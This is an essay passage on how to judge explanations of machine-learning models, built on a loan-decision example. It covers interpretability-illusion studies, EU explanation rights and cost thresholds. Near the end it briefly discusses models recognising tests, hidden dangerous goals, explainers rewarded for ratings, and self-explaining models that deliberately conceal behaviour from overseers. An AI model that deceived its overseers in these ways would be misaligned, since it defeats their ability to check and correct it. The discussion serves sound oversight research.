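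However, the lower rating may not show that she has found the gaps in her knowledge of the model. Meyers and colleagues found that explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. After trying to explain how a zipper works, for example, people said they knew less about how snow forms. Ratings often fall the second time people are asked for them, but the effect remained in two experiments that included a comparison group that explained nothing.

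Meyers and colleagues think people may generalise a feeling of ignorance from one subject to others. If so, an officer who has struggled to explain the rule might become less sure of everything, including things she understood well. This would make her more cautious, which could be good, but the lender would not learn from it what she had misunderstood. The lender can see from her answers whether she knows that the rule is unreliable for self-employed applicants, so it doesn't need a second rating.

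In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested people on versions of Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward and counterfactual simulation, and on a third task, checking whether a given recommendation follows from the explanation. The questions were about the diets and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. The researchers recorded accuracy and speed, and separately asked people how easy the explanation was to use. In all three tasks, defining new concepts affected performance more than repeating terms did.

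In the example, loan officers predict 70 per cent of the model's decisions without seeing any explanation, so a test using ordinary applications would mostly measure their existing knowledge of lending. The lender could learn more from applications on which common sense and the rule disagree, and from pairs that differ in a single detail. Newton got the right answer to the original dice problem, but he would have failed a test that required him to apply his explanation to a variation.

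The analyst needs testing too, since she is at least as likely as the officers to feel that she has understood. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) recommends that scientists preregister their studies, recording their hypotheses and plans before they collect data. The analyst could write down which applicants she expects the model to refuse, and why, before she runs it on them. If she is wrong, she cannot persuade herself that she had expected the result.

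Tests can improve decisions as well as measure understanding, though people may not enjoy them. In a later experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues forced people to think, for example by having them decide for themselves before they saw an AI system's recommendation. People then accepted fewer wrong recommendations than with ordinary explanations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance the most. A lender that chose its procedures based on its officers' satisfaction would probably have rejected the ones that worked.

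The weak form of the comprehension rule fails on this evidence. The officers could have given their rating of 6 out of 7 whether they understood the model well or poorly, or simply because the explanation was well written. The lender might still collect ratings for other purposes, since officers may not use an explanation they find confusing. But a high rating is no reason to stop working on the explanation. Nor does a low rating show that it has failed, since people sometimes learn most from explanations that leave them feeling less sure.

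The strong form still holds for what the test covered. The improvement from 70 to 90 per cent shows that officers can use the rule to predict the model's decisions on applicants like those in the test. Likewise, the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero showed that they could find its moves in new positions, which is what the researchers wanted them to be able to do. But the lender wants officers to predict the model only so that they can find wrongful refusals, and they found 12 of 40 with or without the rule.

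If the lender wants to keep comprehension as its standard, it has to test officers on the judgement they will make. It could mix the 40 wrongful refusals with sound ones and ask officers to decide each case and give their reasons. It should report separately how many wrongful refusals they catch and how many sound ones they wrongly overturn, because an officer who overturned every refusal would catch all 40. This makes the comprehension rule very close to the usefulness rule, but the two would still differ if officers caught more of the wrongful refusals while giving reasons that had nothing to do with how the model works.

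## Whether an explanation can be understood, pass its tests and still be wrong

An officer who gives the wrong reason for a refusal may have misunderstood the analyst's explanation, or the explanation itself may be wrong, even if she tested it first. Researchers have found explanations that were easy to understand, passed a reasonable test and then failed another. Defenders of testing can often reply that the first test was too weak, but this is harder to argue when many conflicting explanations of the same network all get a perfect score.

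### A neuron with several meanings

Researchers often try to work out what a part of a network responds to by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) used this method in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* to study BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT's final layer represents a sentence with the activity of 768 units, or neurons. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most strongly included questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to detect questions about songs.

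The researchers then tried other texts. The neuron responded most strongly to Wikipedia sentences that began with a date, such as an account of an air battle on 15 September 1940. In novels, it responded to sentences in which a character took out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had seen only the Quora questions would have had a clear explanation and no reason to doubt it.

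To find out how common this was, six annotators looked at sets of ten sentences, with two annotators per set, and recorded any pattern they saw. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether they were the ten that most activated a neuron or ten chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons but only 4 of 29 random sets, so they were not just seeing patterns everywhere. Yet the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Both annotators also found patterns for 27 of 33 random directions, which mix the activity of all the neurons in arbitrary proportions, so a readable pattern was not evidence that a neuron had a special role.

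This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activity, so the ten sentences that score highest in any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each dataset also covers a narrow range of language, so the top ten come from a different group of similar sentences in each dataset. Some meanings held more widely. Within a single dataset, for 23 to 30 per cent of the pairings of a word with a neuron, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activity rose. Only 1.9 per cent of pairings showed a steady trend in all four datasets, but that is still far more than expected by chance.

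Defenders of testing can easily answer this case, because nobody had tested the label "questions about songs" on anything except the sentences it was based on. The label might even be a fair description of what activates the neuron in text from Quora, but it was a mistake to assume that it applied everywhere. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets to catch such mistakes.

### When a close match fails on new data

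An explanation that passes tests on new examples may still be wrong if those examples resemble the old ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on sequences of brackets, such as "([]{})", in which each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model compares lists of numbers representing positions in the sequence to select which earlier bracket to attend to.

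Researchers often simplify such lists before interpreting them, by keeping only the few dimensions along which the numbers vary most. Friedman and colleagues put the simplified lists back into the model and checked whether its predictions changed. With only four dimensions, the model made nearly all the same predictions on new sequences with familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original model was still almost perfect, but the simplified one often made different predictions. An analyst who trusted the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original handles unfamiliar arrangements.

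The simplified lists seemed to capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth. These were enough for familiar sequences, but the original model also used finer details to handle new ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a detail can account for little of the variation in a model's activity and still matter in unusual cases. A method that keeps only what varies most would then discard the detail needed to predict the model's behaviour in those cases.

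Another simplification had the opposite fault and would have led an analyst to overestimate the model. The original model gave most of its attention to one earlier bracket and a little to others, while the simplified version attended only to that one bracket. It matched the original on both familiar and unfamiliar arrangements, but was slightly more accurate when the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. The simplification therefore passed one test on new data and failed another. An unrepresentative sample could not have caused the fault, because this simplification does not use a sample.

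The researchers found a similar problem in models trained on Java programs to predict the next character of code. Simplified versions of these models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The biggest gaps came when a model had to repeat a word from earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention head cut agreement on such words to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. Deeper nesting in Java caused no noticeable gap, however, so an unfamiliar input does not always expose a bad explanation. The models were small, and the experiments do not show how large the gaps would be in a modern language model.

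Defenders of testing can reply that the lender should also test the debt rule on unusual applicants. This takes little effort, because the analyst can invent applications from students or people with very high incomes, run the model on them and compare its decisions with the rule's, without knowing which applicants would repay. But she still has to think of the right kinds of applicant to test, because the rule could match the model's decisions for students and not for pensioners.

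### Changing behaviour through a dormant pathway

Tests that change something inside the model can also support a wrong explanation, though they seem safer than matching outputs. One such test is patching, which replaces some of the model's activity on one input with its activity on another. Researchers can patch a whole component or only one direction in its activity. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction can have exactly the predicted effect even though the model does not normally use that direction.

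Their simplest example is a network that copies a number, x, from its input to its output, y. It has three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x,

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

The number reaches the output only through h₃. The first unit also holds the number but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected to it but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

A graph with h₁ on the horizontal axis and h₂ on the vertical axis shows how patching can mislead. An input of 1 is at (1, 0), and an input of 5 is at (5, 0). Suppose we patch from the second input into the first, but only along the diagonal, where h₁ and h₂ rise equally.

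1. Find the point on the diagonal closest to each input. These are (0.5, 0.5) for the input of 1 and (2.5, 2.5) for the input of 5.
2. Subtract the first from the second, which gives (2, 2).
3. Add this to the original point, (1, 0), to get (3, 2).

The second unit is now 2, a value it never has on any real input. The third is still 1, so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves exactly as if its input had been 5, so a researcher could easily conclude that it stores the number along the diagonal.

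Patching h₁ alone would leave the output at 1, because the output doesn't depend on h₁. Patching h₂ alone would do the same, because h₂ is zero for both inputs. Patching both units completely would move the point to (5, 0), and the output would still be 1. Only patching along the diagonal changes the output, because it uses information from the disconnected unit, h₁, to activate the dormant unit, h₂.

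### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small as it completed sentences about Mary and John. They studied a block of 3,072 units in layer 8 that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to this task. At least three quarters of the dimensions of the block's activity don't affect its output, so a search has many disconnected directions it could use.

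They looked for where the model represents whether the repeated name came first or second. Their method, distributed alignment search, adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured by the difference in logits. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

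| What the researchers patched | Block of units in layer 8 | Main stream of activity after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7 per cent | 140.7 per cent |
| Only the part connected to later steps | 13.5 per cent | 127.5 per cent |
| All the activity there | −8 per cent | 123.6 per cent |

The main stream is the running total to which every component adds its output. The direction there kept most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching everything gave a similar result. In the block, most of the effect came from the disconnected part, and patching everything slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. The researchers had measured the effect on names and sentence templates not used in the search, so testing on new data did not reveal the problem.

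They also replaced the block's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding a direction with an effect therefore did not show that GPT-2 had learned to use the block for this task.

The same problem affects attempts to find where a model stores facts. In a larger version of GPT-2, patching one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, but the effect disappeared when the disconnected part of that direction was removed. Makelov and colleagues also showed that a popular method of editing facts is roughly equivalent to an intervention of this kind. This would explain why such edits work even in layers where other tests suggest the fact is not stored, and it means that a successful edit does not show where the model stores the fact.

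### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activity naturally varies in directions that don't affect later parts of a network, so a genuine representation can have a disconnected part too. They see the new pathway as a fact about the network's geometry that interpretability methods should be able to find.

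They use the copying network to argue that the test for an illusion is faulty. The direction along h₃, written as (h₁, h₂, h₃), is (0, 0, 1). It splits into a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). They calculate that patching with the connected part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. This is an 80 per cent loss of effect, so h₃ seems to fail the test even though everyone agrees that it carries the number.

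This calculation uses a vector shorter than 1, but Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1. Rescaling the connected part to that length gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the result for h₃ even worse, which seems to be a mistake. But the misleading diagonal also passes after rescaling, because removing the disconnected directions from a network with one output leaves only one direction. The test therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network. It is less trivial in GPT-2, whose block has 768 outputs.

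They object to the GPT-2 evidence because the patch made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases. In their own work, they often see the predicted change in about 85 per cent of cases, so they would interpret 4 per cent as a failure to find anything. They add that a halved preference can mean very little. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505, a patch that lowers this to 0.5025 roughly halves its preference without changing its answer.

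That example is not typical of GPT-2, which favours the right name by odds of about 33 to 1. A reduction of 46.7 per cent would lower those odds to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this reduction matters because several components often contribute to one answer, and three patches of this size would be enough to change it. Still, a researcher who required a patch to change most answers would have rejected the direction in the block and accepted the one in the main stream.

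Wu and colleagues make a stronger objection to the experiment on facts. The search found a direction using a single pair of facts, and the experiment tested it on the same pair, so the search may have learned only to produce that answer. They would expect a proper test to use many facts and keep some out of the search.

The two groups agree about much of what GPT-2 does. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also found that the block carries hardly any information about the order of the names, while the main stream carries a great deal. The groups still disagree about what to call a pathway that only an intervention opens. Makelov and colleagues concede that the block might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and that a patch might separate them. They think this is unlikely, partly because such a direction should exist in every similar block between two parts of a circuit,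 regardless of the block's weights. They also admit that nobody has a good definition of the true explanation to compare an illusion with.

Whether an explanation is good enough depends on what the analyst wants it for. A direction that controls the model's output is useful if she wants to control it, but a pathway that was inactive when the unaltered model refused an applicant is the wrong explanation for that refusal.

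### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether strict tests leave only one explanation. They trained a network with two layers of three hidden units each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

They first ran each candidate circuit as a separate network, with every other unit and connection removed, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they went through each of the 85 layer by layer and listed every logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with each unit's activity. This produced 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

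They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then outputs 1 if either is true. For each algorithm, the researchers tried every way of matching its steps to groups of units. They tested a match by changing a step in the algorithm and the corresponding activity in the network, then comparing the outputs. Even with only these two algorithms, 159 matches passed every test, including at least one for each algorithm.

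The problem grew with the size of the network. The median number of interpreted circuits was 38 with two units in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, presumably because it had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

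These totals exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit, and the first two differ only in what the last gate would do if both its inputs were 0, which never happens in that circuit. Two of the algorithms they matched to the same network are also the same calculation in different notation, since one uses "not both" and "at least one" where the other uses "both" and "neither". But the two algorithms for XOR described above do compute different intermediate values, and both passed the strictest test.

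Large language models may behave differently from networks with six hidden units. They are trained to do far more, so fewer explanations might fit them. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

### Mappings that do the computation themselves

To compare an algorithm with a network, a researcher needs a mapping from the network's activity to the algorithm's steps. Most studies use simple linear mappings, in which a step corresponds to a direction in that activity, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, a sufficiently powerful mapping can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights could not do the task about Mary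 and John, but the researchers still matched them to an algorithm for it and got a perfect score on the intervention test.

Suppose the loan model's internal activity is slightly different for every applicant. A long enough table could then translate each pattern of activity into the applicant's ratio of debt to income, and another could translate the same patterns into the number of missed payments. Each table would make it look as if the model had calculated the quantity, when the person who wrote the table had supplied it. An analyst therefore has to limit how complicated the mapping can be, and should set the limit before seeing the score.

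### What a random network can reveal

One way to check for this kind of mistake is to run the same method on an untrained network. Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work on saliency maps for images, which found that some popular methods gave much the same results for trained and untrained models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that features from language models with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those from trained models.

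Features found in a random model can be real. The model's activity still depends on the words in the text, so a feature may respond reliably to a particular word. But such a feature, however readable, is not evidence of what training has taught a model. If an analyst's method scores 85 per cent on the lender's model and 80 per cent on an untrained copy, she cannot treat the 85 per cent as a measure of how well she has explained what the model learned.

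A random control means different things for different claims. Méloux and colleagues also found several valid explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate. These explanations could correctly describe how the networks computed the gate, but not what the networks had learned, since they had learned nothing.

### Whether several good explanations are a problem

Simon's house seller, who will accept any offer above $15,000, would not worry if two buyers made one. A threshold is not meant to leave only one option, and a satisficer, who takes the first option that meets it, stops before finding out how many others do. Someone who accepts the first explanation to pass a test should therefore expect that others would have passed too.

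Méloux and colleagues discuss three main responses:

- Accept any explanation that helps people predict the model, control it or make decisions.
- Tighten the criteria, for example by requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify causally whatever it leaves out.
- Require an explanation to pass many different kinds of test, as researchers do in neuroscience.

They doubt that simplicity alone could settle the matter, since it would be strange to dismiss a completely different explanation for using one more unit. They also say a unique explanation may be unattainable. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, start from different quantities but make identical predictions.

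Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, welcome having several explanations and reject the idea that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists can study an organism, its organs, its cells, or the membrane channels whose opening and closing explains a neuron's firing, and no single level is the real one. Similarly, someone who wants to detect deception may need to divide a network differently from someone who wants to control its outputs.

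This is convincing for explanations at different levels, since an account of a cell does not contradict an account of the organ it belongs to. But it does not settle the XOR case, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations that had the same purpose and simplified the network in the same way. Either a particular unit's activity represents "at least one input is 1", or it represents "only the first input is 1", or what it represents has no single answer.

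Whether the conflict matters depends on what people will do with the explanation. If two explanations differ only in what a gate would do with inputs it never receives, people who use the network as it is don't have to choose between them. But if a lender wants to stop the model from using postal codes, and two explanations locate that use in different units, choosing the wrong one could leave the discrimination in place. The first option on the list is therefore reasonable only if the analyst specifies which predictions and interventions the explanation has to get right. An analyst who is satisficing can then accept rival explanations as long as they agree on those.

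### Which checks catch which mistakes

A single additional test would not have caught all of these problems.

| Check | Mistake it can reveal | Mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from another source | A label that fits only one dataset | A pathway that opens only when someone patches the model |
| Inputs unlike the training data | A simplification that drops details needed in unusual cases | Failures on kinds of input that nobody tried |
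| Patching the whole component, and the connected part alone | An effect that relies on disconnected activity | Real signals that normally cancel out |
| The same method on a network with random weights | A method that would give a similar result for any network | A wrong explanation from a generally sound method |
| A rival explanation that meets the same thresholds | A choice that the tests have not settled | Rivals that nobody thought of |

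The lender's best first step is probably to look for a rival rule. Suppose the analyst finds a rule based on missed payments that also matches the model on 940 of the 1,000 applications. If the two rules make their 60 errors on different applications, they disagree on 120, and each matches the model on half of those. More applications of the same kind would probably leave them tied.

The analyst can test the debt rule against its rival by changing one thing at a time. The applicant whose debt is 46 per cent of her income was refused, so the analyst could lower the figure to 35 per cent, leave the missed payments as they are, and run the model again. An approval would support the debt rule, and another refusal would support the rival. She should repeat this with many applicants, and avoid combinations so unusual that the model might treat them differently from any real application.

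If the debt rule performs best, she has good evidence that lowering debt changes the model's decisions for such applicants, which is what someone planning to apply again needs to know. To claim that the model also calculates the ratio of debt to income internally, she would have to find that calculation with a simple mapping, show that the effect of patching it does not depend on a disconnected direction, and show that the calculation is harder to find in an untrained copy of the model.

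## Who has to understand, and how much error the stakes allow

If the analyst can show that lowering an applicant's debt changes the model's decision, she can tell the applicant something useful. But the loan officer, the engineer who maintains the model and the regulator who supervises the lender will each want to know something else, and each may tolerate a different amount of error. So people who agree on how to measure an explanation still have to agree on who should receive it and what score is high enough.

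### One explanation, several recipients

*Explanation for Whom?* (2026), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a developer and a regulator who carefully read the same chart of how much each input contributed to a decision, but can still disagree about whether it explains anything. Researchers usually judge such a chart by properties like faithfulness, sparsity and stability, which concern its relation to the model and reveal little about whether it answers the reader's question.

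The people who might read the debt rule have different questions too.

| Recipient | What she wants to do | Evidence that an explanation is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Contest the refusal or apply again | It is accurate for her own case, and she can use it to do either |
| Loan officer | Find wrongful refusals | She finds more than she would without it |
| Developer | Repair a fault | A repair based on it removes the fault and causes no new ones |
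| Regulator | Decide whether the lender treats people lawfully | It holds for every group, on applications the lender did not choose |

The debt rule may satisfy a salaried applicant, but it doesn't help officers find wrongful refusals. A developer could learn from the rule's errors that the model treats self-employed people differently, but not why. The rule would be nearly useless to a regulator investigating that treatment.

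Broniatowski (2021), in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes explanations from interpretations. An explanation, in his narrow sense, describes the mechanism behind an output, which technical staff need when they debug a system. An interpretation tells someone what the output means for their decision. When a car's engine light comes on, the explanation might be that the software detected an irregular flow of fuel, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

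Broniatowski also finds that people differ systematically in how much detail they prefer and how well they can draw meaning from it. An explanation that works for one group of officers may therefore fail with another. He concludes that developers should tailor a system's output to different types of users.

*Explanation for Whom?* proposes keeping a single record of each decision instead of writing a separate explanation for each audience. In this record, every legitimate question gets its own labelled answer, and any differences between the answers stay visible. Suppose the model refuses a self-employed applicant whose debt is only 35 per cent of her income. With separate explanations, the lender could tell her that the model looks at debt, and tell the regulator that the debt rule matches 94 per cent of decisions. A shared record would show both of them that the rule predicts approval in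 her case. The lender would find it harder to give each recipient a convenient story, but would still have to decide how accurate each answer must be.

### The legal standard in Europe

Under European law, an explanation of an automated decision must be intelligible to the person the decision affects. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a system makes a significant decision about them without human involvement. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this requirement in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

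A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency replied that trade secrecy protected everything beyond what it had already told CK, which was her score and that certain social and demographic data had received "equal weighting". This information suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment had led to the refusal.

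An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not told CK enough. The city authority responsible for enforcing that decision declared itself satisfied, though the agency had added nothing. CK went to court again, and the judges asked an expert what the agency owed her. The expert's list included the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check the answer, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

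The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The information is mainly meant to let a person give her view of the decision and contest it, which she cannot do effectively unless she understands the reasons for it. However complex the calculation, the agency therefore has to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that she can understand which of her personal data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how it used them.

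Under this standard, the lender could not satisfy an applicant with a printout of the model's weights, whether or not philosophers call that an explanation. It also could not send her a clear but false account, because the explanation must describe what the lender actually did. The judgment requires the explanation to be both intelligible and accurate, but it sets no minimum score for either and does not require anyone to test whether the recipient understood it.

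The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. The lender could tell the applicant whose debt is 46 per cent of her income that the model would have approved her at 39 per cent, if the analyst has confirmed this by running the model. In John-Mathews's experiment, such statements helped people change an application but made them worse at predicting other cases. This matters less here because the applicant is asking only about her own case. But she may need more to contest the decision. If she thinks the model penalised her for being self-employed, she cannot tell from a statement about debt whether she is right.

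The lender also has to meet the standard for each person separately. If it sent the debt rule to everyone it refused, it would misinform anyone refused for another reason, despite the rule's 94 per cent average.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes four problems identified by the computer scientist Ed Felten: an algorithm may be secret, too complex for a layperson, unreasonable or unjust. The Court dealt mainly with secrecy and complexity. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. EU countries may not let trade secrets override that person's right in every case. But an applicant could understand exactly how a model works and still want someone to justify it. If the model refuses people because their neighbours defaulted,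 a more accurate account of the calculation won't show that this is fair.

American credit law also requires accuracy. Broniatowski quotes a regulation obliging lenders to disclose their principal reasons for refusing an application and to accurately describe the factors they actually considered.

### The right to explanation in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that can also apply when a person makes the decision based on a model's output. Under *Article 86* (European Commission), people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies to most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, where no other EU law already provides it. BEUC, the European consumer organisation,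 argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must let people effectively challenge decisions.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A recent amendment, published by the Council of the EU (2026), kept this date but delayed the start of the rules that classify systems as high-risk under Annex III to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cobalt lists creditworthiness assessment among the affected uses. Since Article 86 depends on that classification, it probably has little practical effect on lenders until December 2027.

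Even after that date, a private lender might not owe explanations under the AI Act for an older model, because the Act will generally apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. The lender's GDPR duties do not depend on this timetable.

### When more analysis is worth the cost

Neither right specifies what percentage of error is acceptable, so the lender has to choose one. It could compare the cost of further analysis with the cost of the errors that analysis would remove.

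Suppose another round of work costs €4,000 and would halve the 60 disagreements between the debt rule and the model. A disagreement has a cost only when someone relies on the rule, for instance when an applicant pays to restructure her debts and the model refuses her again. If each disagreement costs €200 on average, removing 30 saves €6,000, so the work is worthwhile. If each costs €50, the saving is only €1,500 and the analyst should stop. In general, the lender should continue if

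N × r × c > K,

where N is the number of disagreements, r is the proportion that further work would remove, c is the average cost of each and K is the cost of the work. With these numbers, the lender breaks even when a disagreement costs about €133.

The same calculation shows how far to go. Suppose every additional round costs €4,000 and halves whatever disagreements remain.

| Cost of each disagreement | Rounds worth doing | Agreement at the end |
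|---|---|---|
| €50 | None | 94 per cent |
| €200 | One | 97 per cent |
| €1,000 | Three | More than 99 per cent |

The answer also depends on how many people will rely on the explanation. With 10,000 applications in the same proportions, one round would remove 300 disagreements, saving €15,000 even at €50 each.

Stigler's car buyer follows the same rule. Unlike Simon's house seller, who has a fixed price, the lender has to predict what further work would achieve. If the work had only an even chance of halving the disagreements and otherwise achieved nothing, the expected saving at €200 per disagreement would fall to €3,000, and the lender should stop.

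An analyst rarely knows such odds. A standard fixed in advance is also easier for outsiders to check, because without one, a lender that wants to stop searching could lower its estimate of what errors cost. A sensible compromise is to use rough costs to set a threshold before the work begins, such as no more than 30 disagreements per 1,000 applications, and accept the first explanation that meets it.

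The lender pays for the analysis, but applicants bear the losses from many of the errors. Suppose that, of the €200, the lender loses €50 in staff time and the applicant loses €150. A lender that counts only its own losses will stop, even though spending €4,000 would save €6,000 overall. A regulator could require the lender to count applicants' losses too, or set the threshold itself.

Counting everyone's losses might not make the result fair, because the cheapest improvements might not help the self-employed. The lender would still need a minimum standard for each group. It also has to meet its legal duties, even when an adequate explanation costs more than the errors it would prevent.

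### Claims that a property is absent

The threshold also depends on what the analyst claims. She can show that the lender's model sometimes uses postal codes with one reliable example of an applicant whose refusal becomes an approval when only the postal code changes. To show that it never does, she has to rule out such a case among everyone who might apply. Similarly, showing that a model can deceive its users is much easier than showing that it cannot.

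Suppose the analyst changes the postal codes of 300 randomly chosen applicants and the decision never changes. If the model really responds to postal codes in a proportion p of cases, and the tests are independent, the probability of this clean result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

When p is 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean tests is about 0.05. The analyst can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 per cent, but not that it is zero. Among 50,000 future applicants, a rate of 1 per cent would mean 500 affected people. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, she would need about 3,000 clean tests, and for one in a million, about three million. Whether 300 tests are enough depends on how much harm each failure could do.

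The tests must also be independent and resemble the model's actual use. If the analyst tests 300 slight variations of one application, she learns mostly about that applicant. If she tests only salaried applicants, the 1 per cent limit does not apply to the self-employed. The problem is worse when a model can recognise tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often could, because then no test resembles ordinary use.

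Looking inside the model could provide evidence about cases that nobody has tested. If the analyst could show that no information about postal codes reaches the decision, she would not need to test every applicant. But to show this, she has to account for everything in the model that could carry that information, including other details that reveal where someone lives. An explanation of one circuit can show that the circuit does something, but a dangerous property could be in a part of the model that nobody has explained. The debt rule leaves 60 decisions unexplained, and postal codes might explain some of them.

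A search that finds nothing is worth more if it would probably have found the property. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden dangerous goal, and that a search would find such a goal 60 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean search, the chance that the model has the goal is

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4 per cent.

If the search would find it 95 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 0.6 per cent. Auditing games can help researchers estimate these detection rates, but only for flaws like the ones they planted. The person approving the model needs both the search result and the detection rate to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

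### Explanations made to satisfy people

All this assumes that whoever produces the explanation is trying to get it right. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out that an explainer has to allow for what the other person knows, just as a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to a colleague. They therefore want AI systems to model what people believe and expect. They acknowledge that a system could use the same ability to lie, and that people may not realise an ordinary tool is modelling them.

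An explanation can become misleading without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose the analyst shows officers two versions of the debt rule. One includes a warning that the rule is unreliable for self-employed applicants, and officers rate their understanding at 5 out of 7. The other omits the warning and gets a 6. If she keeps the higher-rated version, she removes the most important sentence. A company that trained a language model to write explanations and rewarded it for high ratings could repeat this choice thousands of times. The ratings would rise but become worse evidence of understanding.

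Refused applicants may be even easier to mislead. Someone who finds an explanation convincing may accept the refusal without complaining. A lender that judged explanations by how few complaints followed could therefore favour explanations that made its decisions seem inevitable. This would defeat the purpose the Court of Justice gave the right to an explanation, which is to help people contest decisions.

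Replacing ratings with a comprehension test would help, but an explainer can also learn to satisfy a test. If the examiner always uses salaried applicants, an explanation that leaves out the self-employed will score as well as one that covers them. The examiner should therefore keep some cases secret, change them regularly and include those where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Models that do not cooperate

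A model that explains its own behaviour might also mislead people deliberately, as Kim and colleagues conceded when they proposed learning through conversation. Such a model could explain itself accurately in ordinary cases, so that people learned to predict it well, and conceal only the behaviour they would want to stop. The recipient could then be satisfied with the explanations and score well on the test while learning little about the danger.

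The remedy is to have someone check the explanation against evidence that the explainer did not supply. She might run the model on cases she chooses, compare its behaviour with the explanation, and examine or alter its internal activity. Ideally she would have no stake in approving the model. In CK's case, the enforcing authority accepted the agency's information even though it conflicted with the actual assessment. The expert's list of other people's scores would have provided a way to check that information.

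A second check is useful only if it doesn't miss the same things as the first. Suppose each of two checks misses a misleading explanation 20 per cent of the time. Both will miss it only 4 per cent of the time if their failures are independent, but 20 per cent of the time if they fail in exactly the same cases. A company that used two copies of one language model as checkers might gain little from the second, particularly if both were copies of the model under investigation.

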